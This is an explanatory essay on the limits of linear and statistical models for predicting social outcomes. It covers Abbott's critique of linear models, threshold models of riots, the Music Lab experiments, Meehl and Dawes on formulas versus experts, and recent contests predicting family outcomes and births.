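In *Transcending General Linear Reality*, the American sociologist Andrew Abbott (1988) gave six conditions a society would have to meet for a linear model to be literally true of it. He objected to the habit of treating these models as pictures of how society works, but he did not dispute the mathematics and thought the models were very useful.

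Abbott compares the cases in a study to a school of fish in a lake. Each fish is a person, a company or a country, and its position represents attributes such as income, age and size. In a linear model, one rule calculates every fish's next position from its present one.

A one-variable explanation requires that the cases being compared stay the same while their attributes change. But companies merge and split. In a study of how a new form of organisation spread among American firms, a merger may look like a strategy that some firms chose, although it also removes firms from the data and puts a new one in their place. A category can also keep its name while the thing it describes changes. Accountancy was an occupation in both 1920 and 1970, but over that period it changed from individuals auditing company books to large organisations that did nearly as much work on tax and planning as on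 auditing.

The second assumption is that small, brief events do not cause large, lasting ones. In a linear model, an effect changes whenever its cause does, so something that fluctuates over two weeks cannot determine something that fluctuates over two years. Abbott's counterexample is an assassination, which can have huge consequences because of when it happens. The 1914 assassination in Sarajevo took moments, but it set off a four-year war because of the alliances and war plans already in place.

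The third assumption is that each variable has only one effect on another. Unemployment has at least two effects on crime. It keeps people at home, where they can guard their property, and gives some people a stronger motive to steal. If a rise in unemployment prevents 100 burglaries and causes 110, a single coefficient will show only the net increase of 10, so unemployment will seem hardly to matter. Abbott describes how David Cantor and Kenneth Land separated the two effects by timing. They argued that welfare and other support delay the motive to steal, so they estimated that effect a year later.

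Fourth, a one-variable explanation assumes that the order of events makes no difference. Suppose that anyone who commits many crimes in two consecutive years becomes a permanent criminal. Two men each committed many crimes this year, but last year one committed many and the other committed none. A model that predicts next year from this year alone gives both men the same forecast, even though only one of them has become a permanent criminal.

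Fifth, researchers who explain each case by its own characteristics assume that cases do not affect one another. Researchers have tried to explain prison sentences by the offender's race, education, age and other characteristics. But a sentence also depends on whether there are free cells, which depends on the sentences that judges have already passed. Two similar offenders may therefore receive different sentences if the prisons are fuller when one of them is sentenced.

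The last assumption is that a variable's effect does not depend on its surroundings. Abbott takes a counterexample from Robert Bates's work on African agriculture. Southern Nigeria had a marketing board for palm oil in the 1960s, and Kenya had one for wheat. The Nigerian government had set up its board with merchants and relied on farm exports for revenue. The growers were small village farmers with few other crops to turn to, and the government taxed them heavily. In Kenya, the growers were few and rich, and had set up the board themselves. Leading politicians had money in wheat, and the government gave the growers good prices and subsidies. No single number for the effect of a marketing board would describe both countries.

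### Two almost identical crowds

When people influence one another, a tiny difference between two groups can produce very different results. Mark Granovetter shows this with an imaginary riot in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Granovetter assumes that people differ in how much they would gain from rioting and how much they fear arrest, and that arrest becomes less likely as the riot grows.

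Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 people are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

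The average threshold has gone from 49.50 to 49.51 and the standard deviation from 28.87 to 28.85, while the number of rioters has fallen by 99. A line through these two cases would predict 9,900 fewer rioters for each one-point rise in the average, in a crowd of 100. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

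A group that is keener to act on average can even end up acting less. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person will act once one other person has. The members are on average far keener to act than Granovetter's first crowd, but nobody acts because nobody will go first.

To predict the outcome, we need the whole distribution of thresholds. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

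r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when r = F(r). Granovetter applied this rule to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. Nothing about the crowd's average opinion has changed.

Chance differences in who turns up can have the same effect. Suppose the thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 residents. About 37% of crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, so no riot will start. Another 14% will contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so that person will riot alone. About half of all crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, while others will produce many. Someone comparing a quiet evening with a violent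 one might look for a change in the city's mood when there had been none.

Granovetter's people know exactly when to join and never act early. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this certainty with a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group now taking part, and m controls how precisely people follow their thresholds. With m = 0.2, someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current level joins with a probability of 12%, and someone 30 points short with a probability of 0.2%. People could also drop out again.

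This extra randomness often made crowds easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko drew thresholds for groups of 100 using Granovetter's critical values, a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the rest failed. With slightly random behaviour, participation reached about 100% in practically every group within 25 steps, because a few people eventually join before their thresholds are met and carry the group across the gap in thresholds that would have stopped it. Groups of 1,000 reached that level within ten steps, but groups of ten remained very unpredictable.

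The crowd that stops at one rioter is therefore fragile partly because the model unrealistically assumes exact thresholds. In large groups that are keen to act, the average may be a decent guide. But in less eager groups, which would always have done nothing under exact thresholds, the same randomness sometimes started a cascade and made the outcome harder to predict. Both papers study models rather than real riots, and neither shows how often real crowds are close to a tipping point.

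### The same songs, different hits

Nobody can rerun history to check whether a hit song would still have been a hit if a few early listeners had chosen differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several histories at once.

Salganik and colleagues built a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands, rate it and then download it free. Across two experiments, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. In each experiment, they randomly assigned about 1,400 visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, and about 700 to each of eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every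 song started with no downloads.

The experimenters used the independent group's downloads to measure how much people liked each song when they didn't know what others had chosen. The eight worlds contained the same songs and similar people, so differences between them had to come from chance and from people's influence on one another. To estimate the effect of chance alone, the experimenters repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and compared the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did.

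The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 in the independent group, but first in one world and 40th in another. Duncan Watts gives these figures in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, and adds that a song in the independent group's top five had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a given world. How much people liked a song still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well.

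Influence also made success more unequal. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are downloaded equally and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads. In the first experiment, which arranged the songs in random order, the coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds. In the second, which listed the most downloaded songs first, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.19 in the independent group. Outcomes also differed about 50% more between worlds in the second experiment than in the first, although this increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

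The effect may have less to do with taste than it seems. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A song's place on the page also mattered. In the second experiment, visitors had almost a 50% chance of listening to the most popular song, but only about a 5% chance for one in the middle of the ranking. So a song could fail because few people heard it, even if those who heard it liked it.

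A chance early advantage or setback does not always grow. The review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a discussion website, some of which were given a false positive or negative vote at the start. The false positive votes led to more positive votes, while the false negative votes led to more votes of both kinds, which roughly cancelled out.

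It is much harder to separate influence from merit in ordinary data. Researchers still disagree about whether basketball players are selected for the NBA's All-Star game partly because they were selected before. In *There Is Cumulative Status Bias and Status Entrenchment in NBA Awards*, Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker (2026) respond to a critique by Peter McMahan and Eran Shor and defend their finding that past recognition matters. Each player's career happened only once, so the answer depends on how well each side's statistics measure how good the players were.

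### When groups and individuals show opposite relations

A relation between two variables can also change direction when researchers move from comparing individuals to comparing groups. Suppose three schools have three pupils each, and we know how many hours of private tutoring each pupil gets a week.

| School | Hours of tutoring (three pupils) | Their marks | Average hours | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
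| A | 0, 1, 2 | 52, 50, 48 | 1 | 50 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 62, 60, 58 | 3 | 60 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 72, 70, 68 | 5 | 70 |

Across the school averages, each extra hour of tutoring goes with 5 more marks, but within every school it goes with 2 fewer. If we ignore the schools and fit one line to all nine pupils, the line rises by 3.6 marks per hour of tutoring.

This could easily happen if families at school C are richer, so that they buy more tutoring and their children have other advantages too, while parents within each school buy the most tutoring for children who are struggling. Each hour of tutoring might add one mark for every pupil, in which case the pupils at school A would have scored 52, 49 and 46 without it. The fitted slopes all describe the data correctly, but none gives the effect of another hour of tutoring.

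In 1950, William Robinson used the 1930 American census to show that states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where most people could read. Sociologists call it the *ecological fallacy* when someone infers a relation among individuals from a relation among groups.

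The opposite inference, from individuals to groups, is also risky. Salganik and Watts give the example of auctions. In real auctions, a low starting price can lead to a higher final price, even though people in experiments tend to value an object more highly when they see a high price first. One likely reason is that a low starting price attracts more bidders, who then compete. Experiments in which people value an object alone leave out this competition.

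### Hayek and the prediction of patterns

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that such difficulties put a permanent limit on social science. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), he argued that we may understand how a complex process works in general but never know enough facts to predict a particular result. We can then predict only a pattern, or the kind of thing that will happen. Evolutionary theory, for example, cannot predict which species will appear next, but it rules out some events, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings.

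Hayek did not expect statistics to remove the limit, because averages and totals treat the members of a group as interchangeable, but in a complex system the result depends on how particular members are connected. Granovetter's two crowds fit this description, since the average threshold does not show the gap that stops the riot from spreading.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek argued that economists tend to prefer explanations based on things they can measure. He thought they had blamed unemployment on too little total spending partly because they had statistics for both. He believed the real cause was a mismatch between where workers were and where demand was, for which nobody had comparable figures. He may have been wrong about unemployment, but economists do tend to favour measurable causes over unmeasured ones, whether or not they are the right ones.

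Music Lab is a rough test of whether patterns are more predictable than details. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with the same songs as the second, but with 2,930 people who were older and more international than the first participants. Success was about as unequal as before, but different songs succeeded. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but now came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. The correlation between the songs' average ranks in the two experiments was 0.52.

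This fits Hayek well, but the comparison between the first two experiments does not. The participants were similar, but the page layout changed. The songs' average ranks across the eight worlds had a correlation of 0.93 between the two experiments, while the typical Gini coefficient rose from about 0.34 to 0.50, so the details were stable and the pattern changed. Hayek could reply that this was not really a prediction of a particular event, because an average over eight worlds is much easier to predict than the result in one. But we still cannot tell in advance which features of something we can predict just from knowing that it is complex.

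Pattern predictions can also be too easy to satisfy. "A few songs will be much more popular than the rest" is true of nearly every music market, and almost no evidence could refute it. Hayek accepted that theories of complex phenomena rule out less than theories of simple ones, and are therefore harder to refute. The threshold model is easier to test because it implies that crowds with nearly the same average should sometimes behave very differently, and it specifies when.

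### The defence of linear models

Someone who uses linear models every day might find much of this criticism unfair. The inputs to a linear model can be almost anything. If the effect of one variable depends on another, the model can include their product:

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂

If history matters, the model can include last year's values as well as this year's. If something happens only above a certain level, the model can include a variable that is 1 above that level and 0 below it. In the tutoring example, a linear model with a separate constant for each school gives the correct slope of −2 within schools and fits all nine pupils exactly.

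Abbott discussed several of these methods and complained that they soon become difficult to interpret. If b₂ is 3 and b₃ is 1, for example, an extra unit of x₂ adds 3 to the outcome when x₁ is 0 and 13 when x₁ is 10. If a researcher measures x₁ from 10 instead of from 0, b₂ changes from 3 to 13, although every prediction stays the same. The researcher therefore has good reason not to call b₂ "the effect of x₂", but can keep the model and report the effect at several values of x₁.

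The number of possible terms is a more serious problem. Abbott discusses a study of economic development in 30 African countries that used nine variables. Nine variables have 36 possible products of two, and 502 of two or more. Data on 30 countries at two dates cannot show which of the 502 matter. Researchers have to choose a few using some theory, and the model's results are only as good as that choice.

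The riot has the same problem. A variable for "somebody in the crowd has a threshold of 1" would distinguish the two crowds perfectly. But only someone who already understood the process would think to include it, and it would be useless for a crowd with a gap elsewhere. If nobody has a threshold of 40 and two people have a threshold of 41, the riot stops at 40 people. A linear model would need a new term for each possible gap, whereas Granovetter's one-line rule covers them all.

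Another defence is that most researchers do not intend their equations as literal descriptions of society. Abbott himself distinguished the *representational* use of a linear model, which treats the equation as the way society works, from the *entailment* use, in which a researcher starts with a theory about some process, works out what relation it implies between two variables, and uses the model to check whether the data show it. Cantor and Land's work on unemployment and crime can be read as an entailment use. The theory is about burglars, householders and welfare payments, and the equation only tests its consequences. Abbott accepted the entailment use, but he thought that many sociologists slipped from it into the representational one.

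A linear model can also simply describe data. In the table above, schools with an extra hour of tutoring have marks 5 points higher on average. That might be all a company needs to know when deciding where to advertise for tutors. But it is a mistake to use this figure to predict what an extra hour would do for a pupil.

Finally, some simple regularities hold remarkably widely. The best known in economics is the *gravity relation*, which the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen applied to trade in 1962. Trade between two countries is roughly proportional to the product of the sizes of their economies, and falls with the distance between them. In logarithms this is a linear model:

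log(trade) = a + b₁ log(size of first economy) + b₂ log(size of second) − c log(distance)

The gravity equation of trade has three inputs, the sizes of two economies and the distance between them, but the effect of distance is a stable relation in its own right. In 2008, Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head reported that 1,467 estimates of the exponent on distance, collected from 103 papers, averaged about 0.9. With that value, doubling the distance reduces trade by about 46%. Traders influence one another, firms merge, and history affects who trades with whom, yet studies keep finding the relation.

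Riots are a similar case. Seymour Spilerman studied racial disorders in American cities between 1961 and 1968. According to Granovetter, he found that the number and severity of disorders in a city depended mainly on the size of its black population, and much less on whether it was in the South. No other characteristic of the cities mattered much. Granovetter's model can explain this. Suppose that a larger population has more incidents that could start a riot, and that each has a 10% chance of becoming a large one. A city with one incident then has a 10% chance of a large riot, while a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one. No one can predict which incident will become a large riot, but the number of riots still increases with population.

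One variable may predict a total well even though each event in it is very unpredictable. This works when the total adds up many fairly independent events, as with trade between large economies. It works much less well when one event sets off the next, because early accidents then grow instead of cancelling out. Even a reliable prediction of the total may be no use to someone who wants to change it. Spilerman's result would help to predict which cities would have more disorders, but a mayor couldn't use it to work out how to prevent one.

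Abbott's criticism of linear models therefore holds only in a narrower form. Researchers can usually add a term for a delay, a context or a sequence once they know that it matters, and they can measure how much accuracy they lose by leaving it out. But they should not assume that a coefficient is a fixed force acting on every case alike. Extra terms also do little about cases that merge, disappear or influence one another. A hundred people in one riot are closer to a single observation than to a hundred. Salganik and colleagues needed more than 14,000 participants to observe 16 histories of a tiny market, and researchers who study real markets usually have only one history to observe.

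## How well do simple models predict social outcomes?

A linear model can leave out most of how a society works and still predict better than an expert who has studied each case. The American psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to this in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, where he asked whether a trained person or a formula is better at using facts about someone to make a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. About 20 studies were available at the time, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

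The oldest of these comparisons dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He scored each man on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether he had held a job, giving one point for each favourable factor. Recht reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. According to Grove and Meehl, prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this score at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

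Extra information did not help the experts much. A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those from a formula that used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these as well as personality scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

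Grove and Meehl also summarise a review of 136 studies that compared predictions by formulas and experts, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. They counted one as clearly better only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula predicted clearly better in 64 studies and the expert in eight, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies, the expert had more information than the formula used. The eight studies in which the expert did better had nothing obvious in common.

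### Why equal weights do so well

A linear model can predict well even if its weights are not chosen to fit the data as closely as possible. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls such a model *improper*. Its weights might all be equal, or even random, as long as each has the right sign. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of the studies Dawes reviewed.

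| Outcome | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois postgraduates' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of Oregon postgraduates | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Some of these are not strong tests of expertise. The judges of grades were graduate students themselves, and the Oregon admissions committee's figure is based on only 23 students. But models with equal weights predicted better than the average judge in every row, and better than models with fitted weights in three of the four.

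This happens because moderate changes in the weights barely change the predictions. Suppose two inputs are uncorrelated, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and the best formula is 2x + y. The plain sum x + y has a correlation of 0.95 with the best formula, so its correlation with the outcome is only 5% lower than the best formula's. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the difference is under 2%.

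Fitted weights are the best weights for the data they come from, but they partly fit chance patterns in that data. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases per input before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones on new cases. Equal weights predicted better in the study of Illinois grades, which had 90 students and ten inputs, while fitted weights predicted better in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 861 people and 11 inputs.

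The inputs also have to be on a common scale. American applicants' scores on the graduate school entrance exam ran from about 500 to 800, and their college grades from 3 to 4, so the grades would barely affect a raw sum of the two. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than fitted formulas.

Dawes argues that the experts did poorly because people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated various features and then judged how severe the disease was overall. The overall judgements did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula based on the doctors' ratings of the features did. People are also inconsistent. A linear model fitted to a judge's past predictions usually does better than the judge, apparently because it applies the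 same weights every time. The judge's particular weights seem to matter little, since random ones did about as well.

Sometimes one variable is enough to predict an outcome well. In one study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to guess which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Used alone, the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better. Dawes singled out this ratio after the results were known, so some of its advantage may be due to luck.

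### When can people trust such a formula?

Dawes gives two conditions. Someone has to choose relevant inputs, and a higher value of each input has to predict a change in the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the other inputs. The relationship can be curved, but it must not reverse. Hours of practice tests would be a bad input over the full range because, in the earlier example, they helped up to five hours a week and did harm beyond that.

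Recht argues that Meehl's contest also favours the formula by design, because it covers only questions with a few possible answers and scores each method on its average success. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. If a prediction p is scored by its squared error, giving all of them the same p produces an average error of

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

A model that predicts the same probability, p, for every prisoner has its smallest average squared error, 0.21, when p is 0.3, the group's own rate. An expert who predicts 0.1 for some of the prisoners and 0.5 for the others has an average squared error of 0.25 if the expert divides them no better than chance.

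Meehl knew that an expert could sometimes correctly distinguish between cases that a statistical model treats alike. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday, which an expert could take into account and a table of past attendance would not. Recht's argument does not explain why experts who had such extra information still failed to outperform the models. They probably identified some real exceptions, but also treated ordinary cases as exceptions.

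A formula based on past rates is reliable only if the future resembles the past. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the old ones lose accuracy, while some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become unreliable within years. A formula can also become less accurate when people react to it. The researchers in Dawes's studies mostly used existing records, so nobody had changed their grades or test answers to suit the formula. If a parole board announced that it would use Burgess's list, prisoners would have a reason to collect points, and the points might then predict reoffending less accurately.

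Even when all these conditions hold, a formula can beat the experts and still be inaccurate. The fitted formula's predictions for the Oregon postgraduates had a correlation of 0.38 with their later ratings, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in those ratings. The committee's correlation of 0.19 corresponds to about 4%. A dean who saw similar figures objected that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes thought people assumed the rest was predictable because they wanted it to be, and he found it remarkable that anyone could predict even 16% of the variation.

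### The Fragile Families Challenge

Dawes usually had only a handful of inputs and a few hundred cases, so better data and methods might still predict outcomes much better. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this with a contest. They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. The study's researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, and tested the children at home.

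The contest data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each family from the child's birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. Participants saw these outcomes for half of the families. The organisers used the other half to check the predictions, and 160 teams made valid submissions.

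The organisers scored each submission by its *holdout R²*, which uses only families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and guessing the average of the training data for every family has an R² of 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

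The organisers also had an expert choose four variables for a simple regression: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The regression's predictions were only slightly worse than those of the best submission and better than those of many others.

The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes. The teams also tended to mispredict the same families, which a weakness in one team's method would not explain. These were usually families with unusual outcomes, such as a child with very high or very low grades.

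Because the six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Compared with a regression on the one variable most closely related to each outcome, the more complex procedure had a median gain of 0.01.

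Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the main carer was married to the child's other parent (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The best single variable for predicting height was the child's sex, which gave an R² of only 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age nine raised this to 0.62, matching the complex procedure.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

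A few thousand families may be too few for machine learning. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) describes a contest with far more data. Researchers submitted over 70 models that used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part used a survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used government registers on all of the nearly six million residents in this age group, with records of work, income, education, housing and family going back to about 1995.

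*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. It scores the models by F1, which combines the share of new parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The best register model scored 0.59. It identified 64% of new parents, and 55% of its positive predictions were correct. The best survey model scored 0.76. It identified 66% of new parents, and 91% of its positive predictions were correct. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve, but the survey model also had smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people.

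The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have children, and when. A model using only this answer scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. A model using basic facts such as age, partner and existing children scored 0.25. The intentions question works well as a single predictor, presumably because people draw on a lot of private knowledge when they answer it. But it depends on honest answers, and people would have a reason to hide their plans if employers used it to decide whom to hire.

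More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much. The register model's score hardly rose once it was trained on about 100,000 people, and the survey model's gains shrank after about 1,000. Two teams tried newer types of model, and both scored 0.57, slightly below the best register model, which combined many decision trees. One team fine-tuned a language model on life histories written out as text, and the other trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of life events.

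The contest took place in 2024, and later work with language models has been more successful. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, fine-tuned a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given part of someone's history, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best other method and 52.9% for logistic regression. It predicted both the event and the person's age at the time correctly in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the next best method.

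The improvement in timing is large, so simple models do not always come close to complex ones. But Liu and colleagues' task was to predict the next event in a person's life, which often follows from an institution's timetable. For example, the next event after starting military service is almost always finishing it. Entrants in the Dutch contest had to predict whether a person would have a child within three years, which no timetable determines.

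### Data, theory or chance?

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide a model's average squared error into the sum of two parts. *Irreducible error* is the variation in outcomes among people whose data are identical. *Learning error* is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for such people.

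Suppose three children have identical data but grades of 2, 3 and 4. The best possible prediction is 3 for each, and its average squared error is 0.67. A model that predicts 2.5 for each has an error of 0.92, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

The name "irreducible" is a little misleading, because a new variable that distinguishes the three children would reduce this part of the error, though more cases would reduce only learning error. New variables also give the model more to learn. A linear model with 1,000 variables and the product of every pair has 500,500 coefficients, and the contest supplied outcomes for only 2,121 families. A good theory could show which of these terms to leave out, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such a theory of how lives develop.

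Researchers also interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families data, including many whose child's grades the best model had predicted badly. On a scale from 1 to 4, the model predicted 3.15 for Charles, a pupil at an online school, but he reported 1.75. That term he had been doing his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out and stopped him, which no survey question at age nine could have captured.

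Other cases suggest that better survey questions might have improved the predictions. Hennessey's predicted grade was 2.71, but her actual grade was 1.25. At age nine she had described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Lola did better than the model predicted. Her grandparents and a neighbour had given her a lot of help, which the survey had not measured.

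Such stories are easier to find after a surprising outcome than before it. Many teenagers play video games in basements without their grades collapsing, so knowing about the basement in advance might have improved the prediction only slightly. The interviewers did not find a small set of missing variables that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

Sivak and colleagues tried to measure how much chance in conception and pregnancy limits prediction. They simulated people for whom only age, partnership and the wish for a child mattered. Those who had a partner and wanted a child tried to conceive every month, but when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth depended on chance. A few other births came from failed contraception. Even a model that used all three facts scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on a simulated population like the survey's, depending on how many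 births were accidental.

The best model built on real survey data scored 0.76, so on these figures biological luck could account for between a quarter and three-fifths of the gap between that and a perfect score. Missing information and imperfect methods may explain much of the rest. But the simulation left out other kinds of luck, such as losing a job or meeting a partner, and assumed that everyone acted consistently on a fixed intention. For births, sample size seems to be the least important limit, and nobody has yet separated the effects of missing information from those of chance in the rest of a person's life.

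### Forecasting change during the pandemic

Forecasting an average for a whole society might be easier than predicting one person's life, because much individual luck cancels out. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast their monthly values for the following year. Six months later, 120 teams joined a second round with newer data.

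The organisers compared these forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a straight line extended from part of the past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen before. The scientists were significantly more accurate than all three methods on only one of the 12 measures in the first round and five in the second. In the first round, they were also no better than a sample of 802 members of the public on eight of the 12 measures.

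Beating all three methods is a hard test, because nobody knew beforehand which would do best. When the organisers compared the scientists with the average of the three methods instead, the scientists did better on three measures in the first round and seven in the second. Teams tended to be more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, relied on past data and used simpler models. But only one of the top teams from the first round was also among the winners of the second, so luck probably played a large part in coming first.

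In the second round, the scientists' errors on political polarisation were about twice those of the straight line, but the line did not do this well in general. On most measures the best simple method varied, and someone choosing a method in May 2020 had no reliable way to pick it. The scientists' failure to beat the simple methods shows that their knowledge of society added little to these forecasts, but not that the trends from before the pandemic continued.

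### Prediction and understanding

By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data, yet nobody could accurately predict the children's lives from the same data. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile these facts. Researchers may understand less than they thought. Prediction may be a poor test of understanding, since understanding can also mean describing groups or identifying causes. Or researchers' understanding may be correct but incomplete, because they can't explain why individual lives are hard to predict.

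Many causes can matter even when they explain little of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a tutoring programme raises grades by 0.3 standard deviations, and a school gives it to a random half of its pupils. Knowing who received the tutoring would explain only about 2% of the variation in grades. The programme could still be well worth paying for, and an experiment with enough pupils could measure its effect precisely. A good predictor can also reveal little about causes. Stated intentions, for example, predict births well but do not show why people want children or what would change their minds.

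Knowing the average differences between groups is not enough for making decisions about individuals. A child protection agency that uses a model to pick out families, for example, needs accurate predictions for those families.

A simple model can nearly match a complex one without explaining much. A four-variable regression came close to the best of 160 submissions at predicting how children's lives turn out, but for four of the six outcomes, even the best submission left about 95% of the variation unexplained, and the regression left slightly more. Similarly, the single variables in Cantrell and colleagues' study nearly matched the complex models for most outcomes because neither could predict much.

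A good holdout score also does not show that a relation will last. In both American studies, the families used for testing came from the same cities and generation as those used for training, and researchers measured their outcomes in the same wave of the survey. Cantrell and colleagues warn that a model in actual use has to predict a later period, when the old patterns may no longer hold, so their own modest figures may be too optimistic. Testing this requires data from later years, which the Dutch registers can provide because they are updated continually. Sivak and colleagues propose repeating the contest with later groups of residents to see whether births become more or less predictable.

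## How can a proxy be kept useful under pressure?

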